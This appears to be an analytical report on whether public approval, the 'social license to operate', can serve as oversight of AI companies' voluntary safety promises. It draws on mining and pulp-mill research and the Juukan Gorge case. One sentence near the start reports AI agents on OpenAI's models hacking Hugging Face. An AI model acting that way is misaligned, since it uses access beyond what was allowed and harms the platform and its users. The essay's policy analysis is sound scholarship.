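# The corporate "social license to operate" and voluntary AI safety commitments: does public trust provide oversight?

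## What a social license to operate is, and how it differs from oversight

A social license to operate is the informal acceptance of a company or project by the people it affects. No office issues this license, no document records it, and the people who gave it can withdraw it. In the 1990s, managers in mining, oil and chemicals used the phrase to mean that neighbors and campaigners would let work go ahead, which a valid permit did not ensure. Business writers now apply it to many other industries, including banking, fish farming and tourism.

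Similar reasoning has entered the debate on artificial intelligence. AI companies have made public safety promises that no law required, and some of their executives ask the public to trust them to keep those promises. The question is whether public approval, and companies' fear of losing it, can serve as oversight.

### The case for self-regulation in September 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. On September 12, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. A researcher who had quit Anthropic had just warned, in a post that went viral, that AI could kill all humans by the end of the decade. Three days after Amodei's call, three other chief executives said publicly that AI companies could handle safety themselves.

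At Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference in San Francisco, Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "The world should trust that we are going to do the right thing," according to MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI boss says world 'right to be afraid'*. His reasons were that it is the right thing and that the company feels the magnitude of the matter. He added that AI companies would "slow down or stop" if they could not keep safety "way ahead of capabilities". He also said that the world was right to be afraid, though accounts differ on what of. MyJoyOnline reports a fear of AI going wrong, while TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ‘the world is right to be afraid’* (2026) reports a fear that some AI companies could gain too much power. On that reading, Altman was asking people to trust companies whose power he thought they were right to fear.

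Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that much of the industry runs on, said on the same stage, "We don't need new laws or regulations." He said a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, and otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, Fortune). In a television interview afterwards, Huang called AI regulation "completely unnecessary" and, according to BolNews' *AI Safety*, pointed to existing laws on product reliability.

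Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in a post on X that companies have a commercial reason to work on alignment, the task of making an AI system act as people intend, because people will not want AI agents that fail to do what they ask. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he wrote. He also said that companies face "significant" liability if their models cause harm, which is the central point of the Reuters report *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026). As evidence, he said Meta had delayed its Muse agent to strengthen security, without waiting for rivals to do the same, and already employed independent evaluators in several areas.

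These positions overlap less than the headlines suggested. Altman had applauded Amodei's call for a slower pace. He also compared AI with aviation. According to 赵's Chinese-language account of the talk, *Altman：AI行业能够应对安全风险，媒体报道方式令人失望*, he credited the safety of flying to a culture of reporting accidents, to experience, and to regulation by federal agencies. He was arguing for self-regulation, so his reference to federal regulation is odd.

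### The argument in four steps

None of the three executives made a full argument, and none used the phrase "social license" in the remarks these outlets reported. The argument below is a reconstruction that puts the request for trust into the form that reasoning about a social license usually takes.

1. An AI company needs public approval.
2. The public withholds approval from unsafe conduct.
3. Losing approval is costly.
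4. So the company will keep its safety promises without outside force.

The most plausible part of the argument is that AI companies need public approval. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal*, an opinion article, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic still spend more cash than they take in. To justify their valuations, they must win more users, persuade businesses and government agencies to buy, and get permits for data centers. Public approval is also low. A March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, cited in Mint's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash*, found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% the previous October.

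Industries have also suffered very large losses after the public turned against them. The IPS Journal article notes that banks faced demands for tighter rules after the 2008 financial crisis, and that public opposition after the 2011 Fukushima accident led the German government to close all of the country's nuclear power plants. Both reactions followed disasters that everybody could see.

The trouble is that "costly" is too weak for the conclusion. A company that weighs only its own interest will keep a promise when breaking it would cost more than it brings in. Write *G* for the gain from breaking the promise and *L* for the loss if the public withdraws its approval. Let *p* be the chance that outsiders learn of the breach, and *q* the chance that, having learned of it, they withdraw approval. The company then keeps the promise only if

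*p* × *q* × *L* > *G*.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all breaches come to light and the public acts on one in five of those. Then *p* × *q* is one tenth, and the loss has to be more than ten times the gain to deter a breach. The argument can therefore fail because *p* × *q* is small, even if the public cares a great deal about safety and can do a company great damage. A company also has some influence over *p*, since it decides much of what outsiders learn. And the gain may come at once, for instance from releasing a product before a rival does, while the loss comes years later or never.

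A different reply is that executives have consciences. This is closer to what Altman said, since he appealed to the company's motives and not to any penalty. It may be true of him, but if so, public approval plays no part in keeping the company safe, and the public has only his word to go on. A poll can measure how much people trust a company, but it can't establish whether the company is trustworthy, meaning that its conduct deserves that trust.

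Zuckerberg's version depends less on general approval than on competition and liability. Competition for customers gives a company a reason to build agents that obey their users, but a weaker reason to protect bystanders, because an agent can do exactly what its user wants and still injure somebody else. Liability can cover bystanders, but it is law, and courts impose it whether the company agrees or not. A company that behaves well for fear of a lawsuit is therefore responding to outside force, and Zuckerberg is in effect arguing that the existing force is enough. Thomas notes that weeks before the post, Meta had agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by US states that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. One can read the settlement as proof that liability can impose heavy penalties, or as a reminder that it usually arrives after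 the alleged harm.

The four steps do not capture a more modest position. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* that voluntary commitments are a start, and that enforceable standards and independent oversight have to follow. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, sounded partly like this when he described a joint effort with other companies on safety standards, "building a voluntary effort now, with or without government support". Someone who holds this view can accept every objection above, because promises may be worth having while legislators work, even if nothing compels a company to keep them. The objections apply to the stronger claim that the promises make legislation unnecessary.

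Some people inside the industry also criticized that stronger claim. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that leaving AI completely unregulated meant "rolling dice with immense risks". Patrick Hillman, an executive at the AI company Logical Intelligence, asked companies that call their work dangerous to "show us what you are prepared to stop doing".

### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "social license to operate" was in use before March 1997, when Jim Cooney, a mining executive, used it at a World Bank conference. Most histories credit him with it, and Breakey (2023), in *The Social Licence to Operate*, still largely follows that account. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, documents earlier uses. Florence Hamrick used the phrase in a doctoral thesis on colleges that she defended in November 1995. A Shell director, John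 Colligan, used it in a speech in June 1996, and Henson Moore used it in a paper-industry magazine that October. All three used it as if their audiences already knew it, and when Vanclay wrote to Moore in 2018, Moore replied that he had not invented it.

The shorter phrase "licence to operate" is older. Vanclay traces it to the Tomorrow's Company inquiry into what makes businesses succeed in the long term, which Britain's Royal Society of Arts ran from 1993 to 1995. The inquiry's final report used the phrase 14 times without defining it, but in context it plainly means public confidence that a company's operations and conduct are legitimate. According to the report, old-fashioned companies cling to the idea that the law adequately describes what the public will accept. Mark Goyder, who directed the inquiry, told Vanclay that he had heard of the idea in 1992 from Bob Malpas, a former managing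 director of BP. Malpas said it was common in the extractive industries.

Chemical companies were using the phrase at about the same time. In 1993 the Financial Times reported that the aims of a community team at ICI, a British chemicals group, included "to protect and develop licence to operate". Brad Gentry of Yale, one of the first academics to use the longer phrase in print, seemed to recall chemical companies or their trade associations using it, and thought it might be connected with Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary safety program. Vanclay treats this as a lead and concludes that nobody knows who coined the term.

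The history matters to the argument because the speakers were mostly managers describing a business risk. Goyder already saw in 1993 that good conduct might help business avoid regulation. He also noticed that the behavior of business as a whole would affect each company's license, which makes the four-step argument harder to sustain. If the public judges an industry together, a reckless company keeps all of *G* but bears only a fraction of *L*, because its careful competitors share the loss. A careful company therefore cannot protect its standing by its own efforts alone.

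### Social, legal and economic licenses

Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002), in *Social License and Environment Protection*, start from an older view that a company met its social obligations by obeying the law. They use paper mills to study why some businesses go beyond compliance, holding themselves to stricter standards than the law requires. To explain this behavior, they consider the social license alongside an economic license and a regulatory or legal license.

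The **legal license** consists of the permits and rules that a public authority sets and can enforce. The **economic license** is what customers, lenders and shareholders demand in return for their money. The **social license** is acceptance by everyone else the company affects, and by customers, lenders and shareholders in their other roles, such as neighbors or voters. Zuckerberg is talking about the economic license when he says that people will not use misaligned agents, and about the legal license when he mentions liability. Altman's request for the world's trust concerns the social license.

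In the late 1990s, a new chief executive at the Canadian firm MacMillan Bloedel told its forestry managers to improve the company's social license. They could not find a definition, so they wrote their own: "meeting social expectations beyond the law". Scholars still have not agreed on a definition. Breakey reports that the most common one is ongoing acceptance by stakeholders, especially local people and those who can disrupt the work or make it less profitable. Other writers also require negotiation or sustainable development, so a popular project could still lack a license.

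The differences from a legal license are easier to see side by side.

| | Social license | Legal license |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues it? | No single body. Neighbors, customers, campaigners and the wider public all have a claim. | A public authority with legal power to do so. |
| Where are its terms? | Nowhere in writing. The company has to infer them from what people expect. | In statutes, regulations and the conditions of the permit. |
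| Who checks compliance? | Anyone who takes an interest, with whatever information they can get. | Inspectors, who usually have powers to demand records and enter premises. |
| How does a company lose it? | People protest, boycott or complain to politicians. No fixed moment marks the loss. | The authority suspends or revokes it under a procedure laid down in law. |
| Is there an appeal? | No. The company can only try to win people round. | Usually, to a higher authority or a court. |

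The undefined parts of a social license cause practical problems. Breakey asks whether only the acceptance of people who live near a site counts, or also that of distant organizations concerned with, say, animal welfare. How many people must object, when some families in a town want the jobs and others want the river left alone? And what should a government do once a company has clearly lost its license? A mining company can at least consult the nearby town, but a company whose AI system is used all over the world has no equivalent community to consult, and it is hard to say who could speak for the people affected.

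In Vanclay's view, protest shows that a license is missing, but the absence of protest does not show that people have granted one, since they may be uninformed or resigned. He adds that communities grant the license and that companies cannot simply assert they have it. He would not try to measure it. Yates and Horvath (2013), writing about energy projects, also find it difficult to tell when a project has obtained a social license, which they say can range from an absence of opposition to active support.

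This vagueness lets a company that wants to look responsible mention a certificate or a public meeting and declare that it has the community behind it. Breakey describes a subtler problem in companies that take the social license seriously, but only as a risk to manage. Such a company asks how much misconduct the public will tolerate before protest or regulation follows. It only needs to avoid visibly losing a social license, whether or not it holds one. That is a much lower standard than safe conduct, and a purely self-interested company would choose it under the four-step argument.

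The vagueness can hurt companies too. The public may be misinformed, or a loud minority may claim to speak for it, and a company that has obeyed every rule then has nobody to appeal to. Tim Dare, a philosopher whose work Breakey summarizes, agrees that community acceptance carries some weight but argues that it can't settle by itself whether a practice should go ahead. The public might reject a safe AI system, for example, or welcome a dangerous one.

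Public opinion can still influence what governments allow. IHRB's *Government Approval Not Enough, Businesses Need Social License* quotes Bruce Harvey, a veteran of Australian mining, as saying that without broad local support "you won't get your legal license". In October 2017 the Scottish Government announced an effective ban on fracking and cited the lack of a social license for it, although experts had advised that regulators could make the practice safe. Breakey thinks the concept is most valuable when a company refuses to change and the ordinary channels have failed, because the loss of a social license then gives citizens grounds to ask the government to step in. In Scotland, public disapproval gave the government a reason to act, but the ban depended on the government's authority.

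### Promises, rules and constraints

Three more terms need fixing, because speakers in this debate slide between them.

A **voluntary commitment** is a public promise about conduct that no law requires and that the company can change or drop. Altman's statement that companies would slow down or stop is a loose example. Meta's delay of Muse was a decision about one product, not a commitment, and it leaves Meta free to decide differently about the next.

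**Self-regulation** means that a company, or an industry association it belongs to, writes the rules for the company's conduct and decides whether the company has broken them. The standards that Lehane described would fall under this heading. Such rules can still be strict and detailed, and a company may follow them faithfully for years.

A **binding constraint** is a duty that someone outside the company can enforce and that the company cannot cancel alone. Statutes and contracts both create such duties. For example, a borrower may freely sign a contract with a bank to keep a certain amount of cash in reserve, and the bank can then enforce that promise. So whether a company took on a duty voluntarily does not determine whether the duty is binding.

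### A test of oversight

Public administration scholar Mark Bovens's 2007 definition of accountability helps make "oversight" precise. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Examples include a minister answering to a parliament and a surgeon appearing before a medical board.

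Bovens's account does not limit the forum to courts and officials. A public that questions a company, judges its answers and stops buying its products seems to qualify, so the idea that public trust can provide oversight is worth testing. The five conditions below set out what the relationship requires when the actor is a company with strong reasons to cut corners. They are adapted from Bovens's account but are stricter.

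1. **An outside standard.** Someone other than the company decides what counts as acceptable conduct. Otherwise the company can pass any judgment by lowering the mark.
2. **Information the company does not control.** The forum can find out what happened without relying on what the company chooses to publish.
3. **An independent judge.** Whoever decides whether the company met the standard does not depend on the company for pay, access or position.
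4. **A consequence the company cannot waive.** If the judgment goes against the company, something follows that it would rather avoid and cannot call off.
5. **No exit at will.** The company cannot leave the arrangement, or rewrite it, when compliance becomes expensive.

Public approval does reasonably well on some of these. The public does not work for the company, and the company cannot waive a boycott or opt out of having a reputation. Public approval is weaker on the standard and the information. People expect AI to be "safe", but that expectation is too general to settle whether a particular test result is good enough. Most people also cannot assess the result themselves, and the company that ran the test may hold the only copy. Independent evaluators of the kind Zuckerberg mentioned could help with this if the company cannot choose what they see, suppress what they find or end their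 contract over findings it dislikes.

Altman's promise to slow down or stop does worse, failing all five conditions. On the terms he stated, OpenAI would decide how far ahead of capabilities safety has to be, hold the evidence, and judge whether it had fallen short. It could also end a pause whenever it liked, or withdraw the promise. The promise can still be sincere, and OpenAI may well keep it, but the conditions are about what outsiders could do if it didn't.

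A legal license can also fail to ensure safe conduct, even when it passes the test on paper. A regulator may lack staff or expertise, and Breakey warns that companies can capture their regulators. Still, aviation, the industry Altman held up as a model, comes much closer to passing the test than anything he proposed for AI. An American airline needs a certificate from a federal agency before it can carry passengers, and the agency can suspend that certificate. When an airliner crashes, a separate federal board investigates and publishes its findings.

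## How public approval is earned and withdrawn

The four-step argument depends on the public withholding approval from unsafe conduct. Mining is a good test case because researchers have spent more than a decade asking people why they accept or reject a mine. The answers have a lot to do with how the company treats people, and less than one might expect with how much harm it does.

### Degrees of approval

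In 2011 Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, who both advised mining companies, published an influential model in which people grant a social license by degrees. *Conceptualising social licence to operate* (Stuart, Bond and colleagues, 2023) describes the model's four levels. At the lowest level, people withhold or withdraw the license. At the second, acceptance, they do not object to the project. At the third, approval, they view it favorably. At the highest, psychological identification, they believe the company will always act in the community's best interests, and they share responsibility for the project's success.

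Three beliefs move people up these levels. A project gains acceptance when people see it as legitimate, meaning that it fits their legal, social and cultural norms. It gains approval when they also see the company as credible, because it has dealt honestly with them and kept its word. Identification requires trust, which Stuart and colleagues define as a willingness to accept the risk of loss through somebody else's actions.

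Residents of a town may put up with a new quarry nearby because the company owns the land and went through the usual planning process. They may come to favor the quarry after the company promises to keep its trucks off the road at night and does so for two years. They trust the company, in the sense meant here, once they would let it decide how close to the school it can safely blast.

The top level is a strange goal if approval is meant to provide oversight, because neighbors who believe that a company will always look after them have little reason to check on it. Stuart and colleagues report that companies people have come to take for granted also find it easier to avoid scrutiny. High approval may therefore lower *p*, the chance that outsiders learn of a broken promise.

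Approval is easier to lose than to win because people give bad news more weight than good news, even when the bad news comes from a source they distrust. They may judge a new company by what others in its industry did years earlier. There may also be a level below the lowest one in the original model, where people start to identify with the campaign against the project.

Scholars disagree about whether a social license requires trust. Boutilier and Thomson argue that a company can get one by bringing economic benefits. Other researchers find that trust is central. Stuart and colleagues suggest that the answer differs from person to person, since people who live beside a project are more likely than people far away to care about what they will gain from it.

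### What makes people trust a mine

The best-known attempt to measure these relationships is a 2014 study by Kieran Moffat and Airong Zhang of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They asked people in an Australian mining region about the mine's effects on local services and housing, their contact with the company, and whether they felt the company listened to residents and let them influence decisions (procedural fairness). They estimated how well each predicted trust in the company and acceptance of the mine. Good contact and procedural fairness were both associated with greater trust. Procedural fairness mattered more than the effects on local services and housing, possibly because fair treatment builds trust.

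A later CSIRO study asked similar questions of a larger sample. McCrea, Walton and Measham (2018), in *Stakeholder engagement processes for mining projects*, showed 1,221 people in regional Australia a letter about a proposed mine and asked them to imagine living nearby. They used the answers to build a path model, a set of linked equations that estimates how strongly each attitude predicts the others. The model accounts for 79% of the variation between individuals in trust and 71% of the variation in acceptance.

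The main predictors of trust were how open and honest people thought the company was, how fair they thought the process was, and how much confidence they had in the government's oversight of mining. The harm and benefits they expected from the mine contributed only a little to trust but more to acceptance. Expected benefits had the largest total effect on acceptance of any variable.

The 79% figure probably overstates the strength of the result. The items on trust, fairness and openness were all in one block of the questionnaire, and someone who has just described a company as honest is unlikely to then say they cannot trust it. The model is also based on correlations, so people who already trusted the company may have judged its procedures more favorably. Still, in its national survey of attitudes to mining, CSIRO (2024) again found a strong link between trust and procedural fairness.

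People can reasonably judge a company by its procedures when the results lie in the future or are too uncertain to measure, because a careful process is then the best available sign that the company is trying. But a company can follow a careful process and still pursue a dangerous project, and a poll that mostly reflects the quality of the process will not reveal the danger.

### Raising trust without changing conduct

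The researchers in the 2018 study invented Nortor Mining Corporation and its mine for an experiment. They randomly assigned people to read one of four versions of the letter. The basic version described the mine and invited residents to a meeting. The second added a forecast of 200 to 400 local jobs, the third added information about oversight and consultation, and the fourth included both additions. The researchers also varied what the company wanted to extract (iron ore, coal, technology metals or coal seam gas), but this did not change how people responded to the added information.

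The table gives the effect of each kind of information, compared with letters that lacked it.

| What the researchers measured | Effect of the jobs forecast | Effect of the oversight and consultation details |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the company | None | Rose |
| Acceptance of the mine | None | Rose |
| Intention to oppose the mine | None | Fell |
| Belief that the company is open and honest | Rose | Rose |
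| Belief that the process is fair | None | Rose |
| Harm expected from the mine | None | None |

McCrea and colleagues call these effects small but statistically significant. Nobody knows whether they would last, because people answered the questions right after reading. Two of the results count against treating approval as evidence of good conduct. A forecast of new jobs led people to rate the company as more open and honest, although a forecast is not evidence of either. The oversight details made people more willing to accept the mine but did not reduce the harm they expected from it.

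The oversight letter gave participants good reasons to trust the mining company, if its claims were true. It promised a committee on which residents would hold five of the nine seats, and it described mandatory environmental conditions, heavy penalties for breaking them, and a government review open to public comment. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the company's promises from that of the legal penalties, because the same letter contained both. Confidence in the government's oversight also rose, so some of the extra trust in Nortor may have been trust in the law.

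The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC that people should aim to trust the trustworthy and distrust the untrustworthy, rather than aim for more trust. To do this, they need evidence of who is trustworthy. Suppose two mines leak the same amount of waste into a river. One hires a friendly liaison officer and opens its gates to visitors, and people begin to trust it, although it leaks as much as before. The other repairs its leak and tells nobody, so it becomes more trustworthy, but a survey of public trust would show no change.

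Stuart and colleagues identify three beliefs behind trust: that a company can do what it promises, that it means well, and that it sticks to acceptable principles. Outsiders can check a company's ability against test results and its principles against its record of keeping promises. Good intentions are much harder to check, and Altman's appeal at Dreamforce relied largely on them.

### Perceived and deserved legitimacy

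The word "legitimate" has two meanings in this literature, and the difference affects what public approval is evidence of. The sociologist Mark Suchman's standard 1995 definition describes legitimacy as a general perception that an organization's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms of some society. An audience can confer legitimacy in this sense even if it is mistaken about the facts. People may do so because they expect to gain from the project, think it morally right, or are so used to it that they no longer question it. Breakey points out that familiarity favors established industries, so new ones may face harder questions about the same conduct.

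In 2016, the business ethicists Geert Demuijnck and Björn Fasterling gave a normative account of the social license that ties it to social contract theory. In their account, an activity is legitimate if it rests on terms that the affected people have good reason to accept. A company that gains people's acceptance by hiding a risk from them therefore lacks a social license.

Either reading is a problem for the four-step argument. If legitimacy is only a perception, a company can have it and still be unsafe. If legitimacy has to be deserved, someone must examine the company's conduct to establish that the company has it, and public approval was supposed to make that oversight unnecessary.

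### The critics and the defense

John Owen and Deanna Kemp, who study mining and communities, argued in 2013 that the social license arose as the industry's response to opposition and is mainly used to keep that opposition quiet. A company with that goal puts what people think of it ahead of what it contributes to their lives. Murrey, Jackson and Volonterio extend this criticism in *Social Licence to Operate* (2023) by contrasting the social license with free, prior and informed consent, the standard under which Indigenous peoples decide about a project before it starts. They argue that talk of a license replaces consent with "acceptance", and that the company then adjusts the project while the mining continues.

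Murrey and colleagues also report that some of the people who developed the concept worked closely with companies. Their literature review is good evidence of how academics and managers have written about the social license, but it cannot establish that the idea weakened resistance at any particular mine.

Owen and Kemp, like Breakey, complain that nobody can say who speaks for "the community", and a company can exploit this. According to Stuart and colleagues, some companies claim a license by treating every issue as local and marginalizing dissenters. Poor or divided communities may be unable to withdraw a license because nothing they do affects the project. Other people hide their disapproval because they fear punishment or because everyone around them seems to approve. This further supports Vanclay's warning that an absence of protest does not prove approval.

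Vanclay nevertheless defends the concept. He agrees with Richard Parsons and Hanabeth Luke, who in 2021 distinguished between assertive and reflexive uses of it. A company uses the concept assertively when it announces that it has a license, and reflexively when it asks whether it has one and is prepared to hear that it does not. Used reflexively, they argue, the idea gives residents a claim they can press against a company whose permits are all in order.

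Vanclay quotes Jerry Ellis, deputy chairman of the mining company BHP, who said in 1996 that a company needed a "social licence", or broad community consent, to operate successfully. Ellis admitted that BHP had failed to understand the communities along the Ok Tedi river system in Papua New Guinea, where sediment from its mine had built up. "We talked to them, but we hadn't listened to them carefully enough," he said. The concept may have helped him see the mistake, but by then the landholders had taken BHP to court and the company had settled with them.

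Public disapproval can have a large effect without a lawsuit. In New South Wales, the coal seam gas industry had reached a stalemate by 2017 despite growing demand for gas. In *Can a social licence to operate be regained once lost?*, Snashall and Genter (2017) attribute much of this to the loss of the industry's social license, which they trace to broken trust and a process that people saw as unfair. Both worked for a consultancy, and their short case study cannot rule out other causes.

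Some supporters of the social license see it mainly as a route to legislation. Umair Ghori and Tarisa Yasin, in a chapter that Breakey introduces, apply the concept to weapons that select and attack targets without human control. They want campaigners to pressure governments by establishing which of these weapons society will not accept, and they think legislation will eventually be needed.

### Juukan Gorge

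Juukan Gorge lies in the Pilbara, an iron-ore region of Western Australia, on the traditional land of the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people, or PKKP. It held a rock shelter that people had used on and off for about 46,000 years. On May 24, 2020, the mining company Rio Tinto destroyed the shelter with explosives to extend an iron-ore mine.

Until then, Rio Tinto had one of the better reputations in its industry for dealing with Indigenous people. In the 1990s, when much of the industry was fighting Aboriginal land claims, its Australian business accepted them as a basis for negotiation. The company had also published its own guide to protecting cultural heritage and signed a formal agreement with the PKKP in 2011. By the usual signs, it held a social license locally and nationally.

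Rio Tinto also had legal consent. Under section 18 of Western Australia's Aboriginal Heritage Act 1972, a minister could authorize a company to destroy a heritage site, and the minister did so for this one in December 2013. Rio Tinto had considered four designs for the mine, three of which would have spared the shelter. It chose the fourth, which gave access to about eight million tonnes of high-grade ore worth an estimated A$135 million. It later admitted to a parliamentary inquiry that it had not told the PKKP about the other three.

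In 2014, after the consent was granted, archaeologists excavated the shelter to save what they could. They recovered about 7,000 objects, including a 4,000-year-old length of plaited human hair, which DNA tests connected to PKKP people living today. The site was clearly far more important than anyone had known when the minister signed. But the Act had no process for reopening a consent when new evidence appeared, and it gave the traditional owners no right of appeal.

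In May 2020 the PKKP asked to visit the gorge in July and learned that Rio Tinto was about to blast there. They tried to stop it, but Rio Tinto replied that its crews could not safely remove the explosives, and the blast went ahead. The PKKP had protested little in public before this, but that did not mean they approved. Their agreement with Rio Tinto restricted what they could say publicly and how they could use heritage law against the company.

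Approval collapsed once the news was out. Parliament opened an inquiry in June. In August Rio Tinto's board published its own review and cut the bonuses of three executives, but kept them in their jobs. Indigenous organizations and large investors, including Australian pension funds, objected that this was far too little. On September 11 the company announced that all three executives, including the chief executive, Jean-Sébastien Jacques, would leave. The chairman, Simon Thompson, announced the following March that he would also leave. The inquiry's interim report, *Never Again* (2020), condemned the company's conduct and found that the law had failed to protect the site. Its final report, *A Way Forward* (2021), called for a new national heritage law, designed with Indigenous people.

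Rio Tinto apologized, stopped mining in the area around the gorge, and in 2022 agreed with the PKKP to fund a foundation as part of a settlement. The departures also gave other mining executives a reason to re-examine the heritage sites on their own leases. But the shelter could not be restored, and Rio Tinto kept its permits and went on mining elsewhere in the Pilbara. Whatever public disapproval its managers expected, it did not stop them from going ahead with the blast. Most of the people who later punished the company had not heard of Juukan Gorge until it was too late to save the shelter.

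The damage to the industry's standing may not have lasted. Between 2014 and 2024, the average trust score for mining in Australia rose from 2.8 to 3.1, which CSIRO still calls modest, and acceptance also rose slightly. These figures don't show whether trust dipped in 2020 and then recovered, and a national average can reveal little about how one community was treated.

Public anger at a mining company helped push Western Australia to pass a replacement for its 1972 heritage Act in December 2021. The new rules took full effect on July 1, 2023. Farmers and other landowners protested that they were confusing and burdensome, and in response the state government announced within six weeks that it would repeal them.

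The government then restored the 1972 Act with amendments. Traditional owners whose rights in the land are legally recognized as native title can now ask a tribunal to review a minister's consent. A company that holds a consent must report new information about the site, and the minister can then change or revoke the consent. If those rules had applied in 2014, Rio Tinto would have had to report what the archaeologists found, and the minister could have reconsidered the consent six years before the blast.

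## How public disapproval becomes a cost to the firm

Whether public disapproval changes a company's plans depends on how it becomes a cost to the company. Rio Tinto's managers went ahead with the blast at Juukan Gorge, although several of them later lost their jobs because of the public reaction. Other companies have spent millions of dollars to prevent complaints about a bad smell. The best-known study of how disapproval becomes a cost examines the paper pulp industry.

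### Fourteen pulp mills

Pulp mills use large amounts of chemicals to turn wood into the raw material for paper, and they have a long history of polluting rivers and giving off offensive fumes. Gunningham and colleagues chose them as a hard test of the social license because competition was intense, profits were unreliable, and a mill could rarely win customers by selling a cleaner product. Environmental managers had to argue hard for money to do anything the law did not require.

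The researchers studied 14 mills that made bleached pulp with the same technology. Seven were in the US states of Washington and Georgia, four in British Columbia, and three in Australia and New Zealand, so the mills faced similar technical problems but had very different neighbors. The researchers picked three mills for their excellent environmental reputation, two for an average or poor one, and most of the others for their location, so the sample was not random. They conducted about 70 interviews, mainly with managers but also with regulators, activists and financial analysts.

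On average, the mills discharged 37% of the water pollution that their permits allowed, counting suspended solids and waste that uses up the water's oxygen as it decays. At the nine American and Canadian mills where the researchers could compare discharges with permits, discharges of oxygen-depleting waste ranged from 18% to 85% of the limit.

Pressure from neighbors may not explain the whole gap between 37% and 100%. Treatment equipment occasionally fails, and a mill that normally pollutes far less than its limit allows can stay within that limit during a breakdown. A mill that fears prosecution therefore has a reason to keep that margin even if nobody nearby ever complains.

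Odor control is better evidence, because several mills paid for more of it than the law required. One spent $13 million on a system that no law required. It had been receiving 300 to 350 odor complaints a year, but had received only about 50 so far in the year of the interview. An interviewee there told the researchers, "The driver is to pacify the community." A mill in Georgia chose to deal with the color of its wastewater, although its permit did not mention color. Managers at a mill beside a busy highway defended the cost of condensers to remove a plume that was 99.5% water, because passing motorists disliked how it looked.

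Gunningham and colleagues compared two mills in the same US state and concluded that the social license was a very important reason for the gap between their environmental records. The mill with the exemplary record stood on the waterfront of a fairly large city that no longer depended on forest products. Office workers downtown could see it, and several environmental groups watched the water around it. The mill with the relatively lax record was the main employer in a small company town, miles from the nearest large city. Both answered to the same agencies under the same laws. Money does not seem to explain the difference either, since the isolated mill belonged to a larger corporation with above-average profits. Still, these are only two mills, and the researchers also found that managers' attitudes affected how a mill responded to pressure.

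A more basic limit is that the researchers could not quantify social pressure, because activists asked different things of different mills and managers changed those demands by how they answered them. The study therefore could not estimate how much pollution a given amount of pressure prevents. It also relied heavily on managers' explanations of their own decisions, and a manager may prefer to attribute an expense to concern for neighbors rather than to preparation for the next regulation. The researchers spoke to activists about only six of the 14 mills.

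The same three researchers, Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, later summarized the pulp research more cautiously in *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (2009). They wrote that, with few exceptions, mills made large, very expensive improvements only when demanding regulations were in force or on the way. Once mills had started, they often did more than the law required. The $13 million odor system is consistent with this summary, but the summary suggests that neighbors acting alone rarely secured the biggest investments.

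Rorie (2013), in *Testing the Influence of Various "Licenses" in Motivating Corporate Environmental Behavior*, gave environmentally minded businesspeople randomly generated stories about a manager who either broke an environmental rule or went beyond it, and asked how likely they were to do the same. Outside pressure from the law, markets and society had mixed effects on their answers. Personal gains and losses from the decision predicted the answers better. Rorie found more evidence that outside pressure matters when she pooled earlier studies of how real firms behaved, but she called for further analysis of how the results varied with each study's methods.

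### Enforcement through law and markets

Nobody can fine a company for breaching its social license. Gunningham and colleagues found that people can enforce the license only indirectly, by persuading someone with power over the company, such as a regulator, court, customer or investor, to use that power.

New Zealand's Resource Management Act gave individuals the right to challenge changes to a mill's permit. One mill received 169 submissions in 1994–95, and 32 people spoke at its hearings. Since objectors could delay new equipment for years, mills had a strong reason to listen to them. In one Australian case, the regulator appeared to prosecute a breach only if enough residents had complained about it. In British Columbia, the provincial government published a scorecard of each mill's major violations. Mill managers took it seriously because they expected the public to be less forgiving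 than the agencies.

The campaign against dioxins, a group of highly toxic compounds, also used market pressure. Mills that bleached pulp with chlorine released dioxins into the water, and in November 1988 scientists found them in shellfish near mills in British Columbia. Greenpeace organized protests and, in Germany, a consumer boycott of chlorine-bleached paper. Shoppers had a personal reason to join because the diapers, coffee filters and tampons they bought contained dioxin. The province tightened its rules in 1989, and in 1991 it ordered mills to stop discharging chlorinated organic compounds, the wider group that includes dioxins, by December 2002. Between 1991 and 1998, the highest discharge of these compounds from any mill in the province fell from 6 kilograms per ton to about 0.7.

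American mills, which had no such rule and exported less to Europe, made much smaller cuts. The Canadian mills faced both the rule and the boycott, so that comparison can't separate their effects. But one American mill in the sample cut these discharges far more than the others because European customers were worried about dioxin in its diapers. Customers could evidently get a mill to cut its discharges without a new law, provided that the pollutant ended up in something they bought.

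Companies could also lose money by doing too much to reduce pollution. Champion, an American paper company, spent $1 billion on environmental technology and systems, including $330 million at one mill in North Carolina. The mill's discharges fell far below the limit that federal rules later set. But the mill had much higher capital costs than its competitors when pulp prices dropped, and Champion sold it in 1999. A Canadian company invested early in pulp made without any chlorine, but customers would not pay the extra price it had counted on. Its managing director lost his job, and other mills noticed what had happened.

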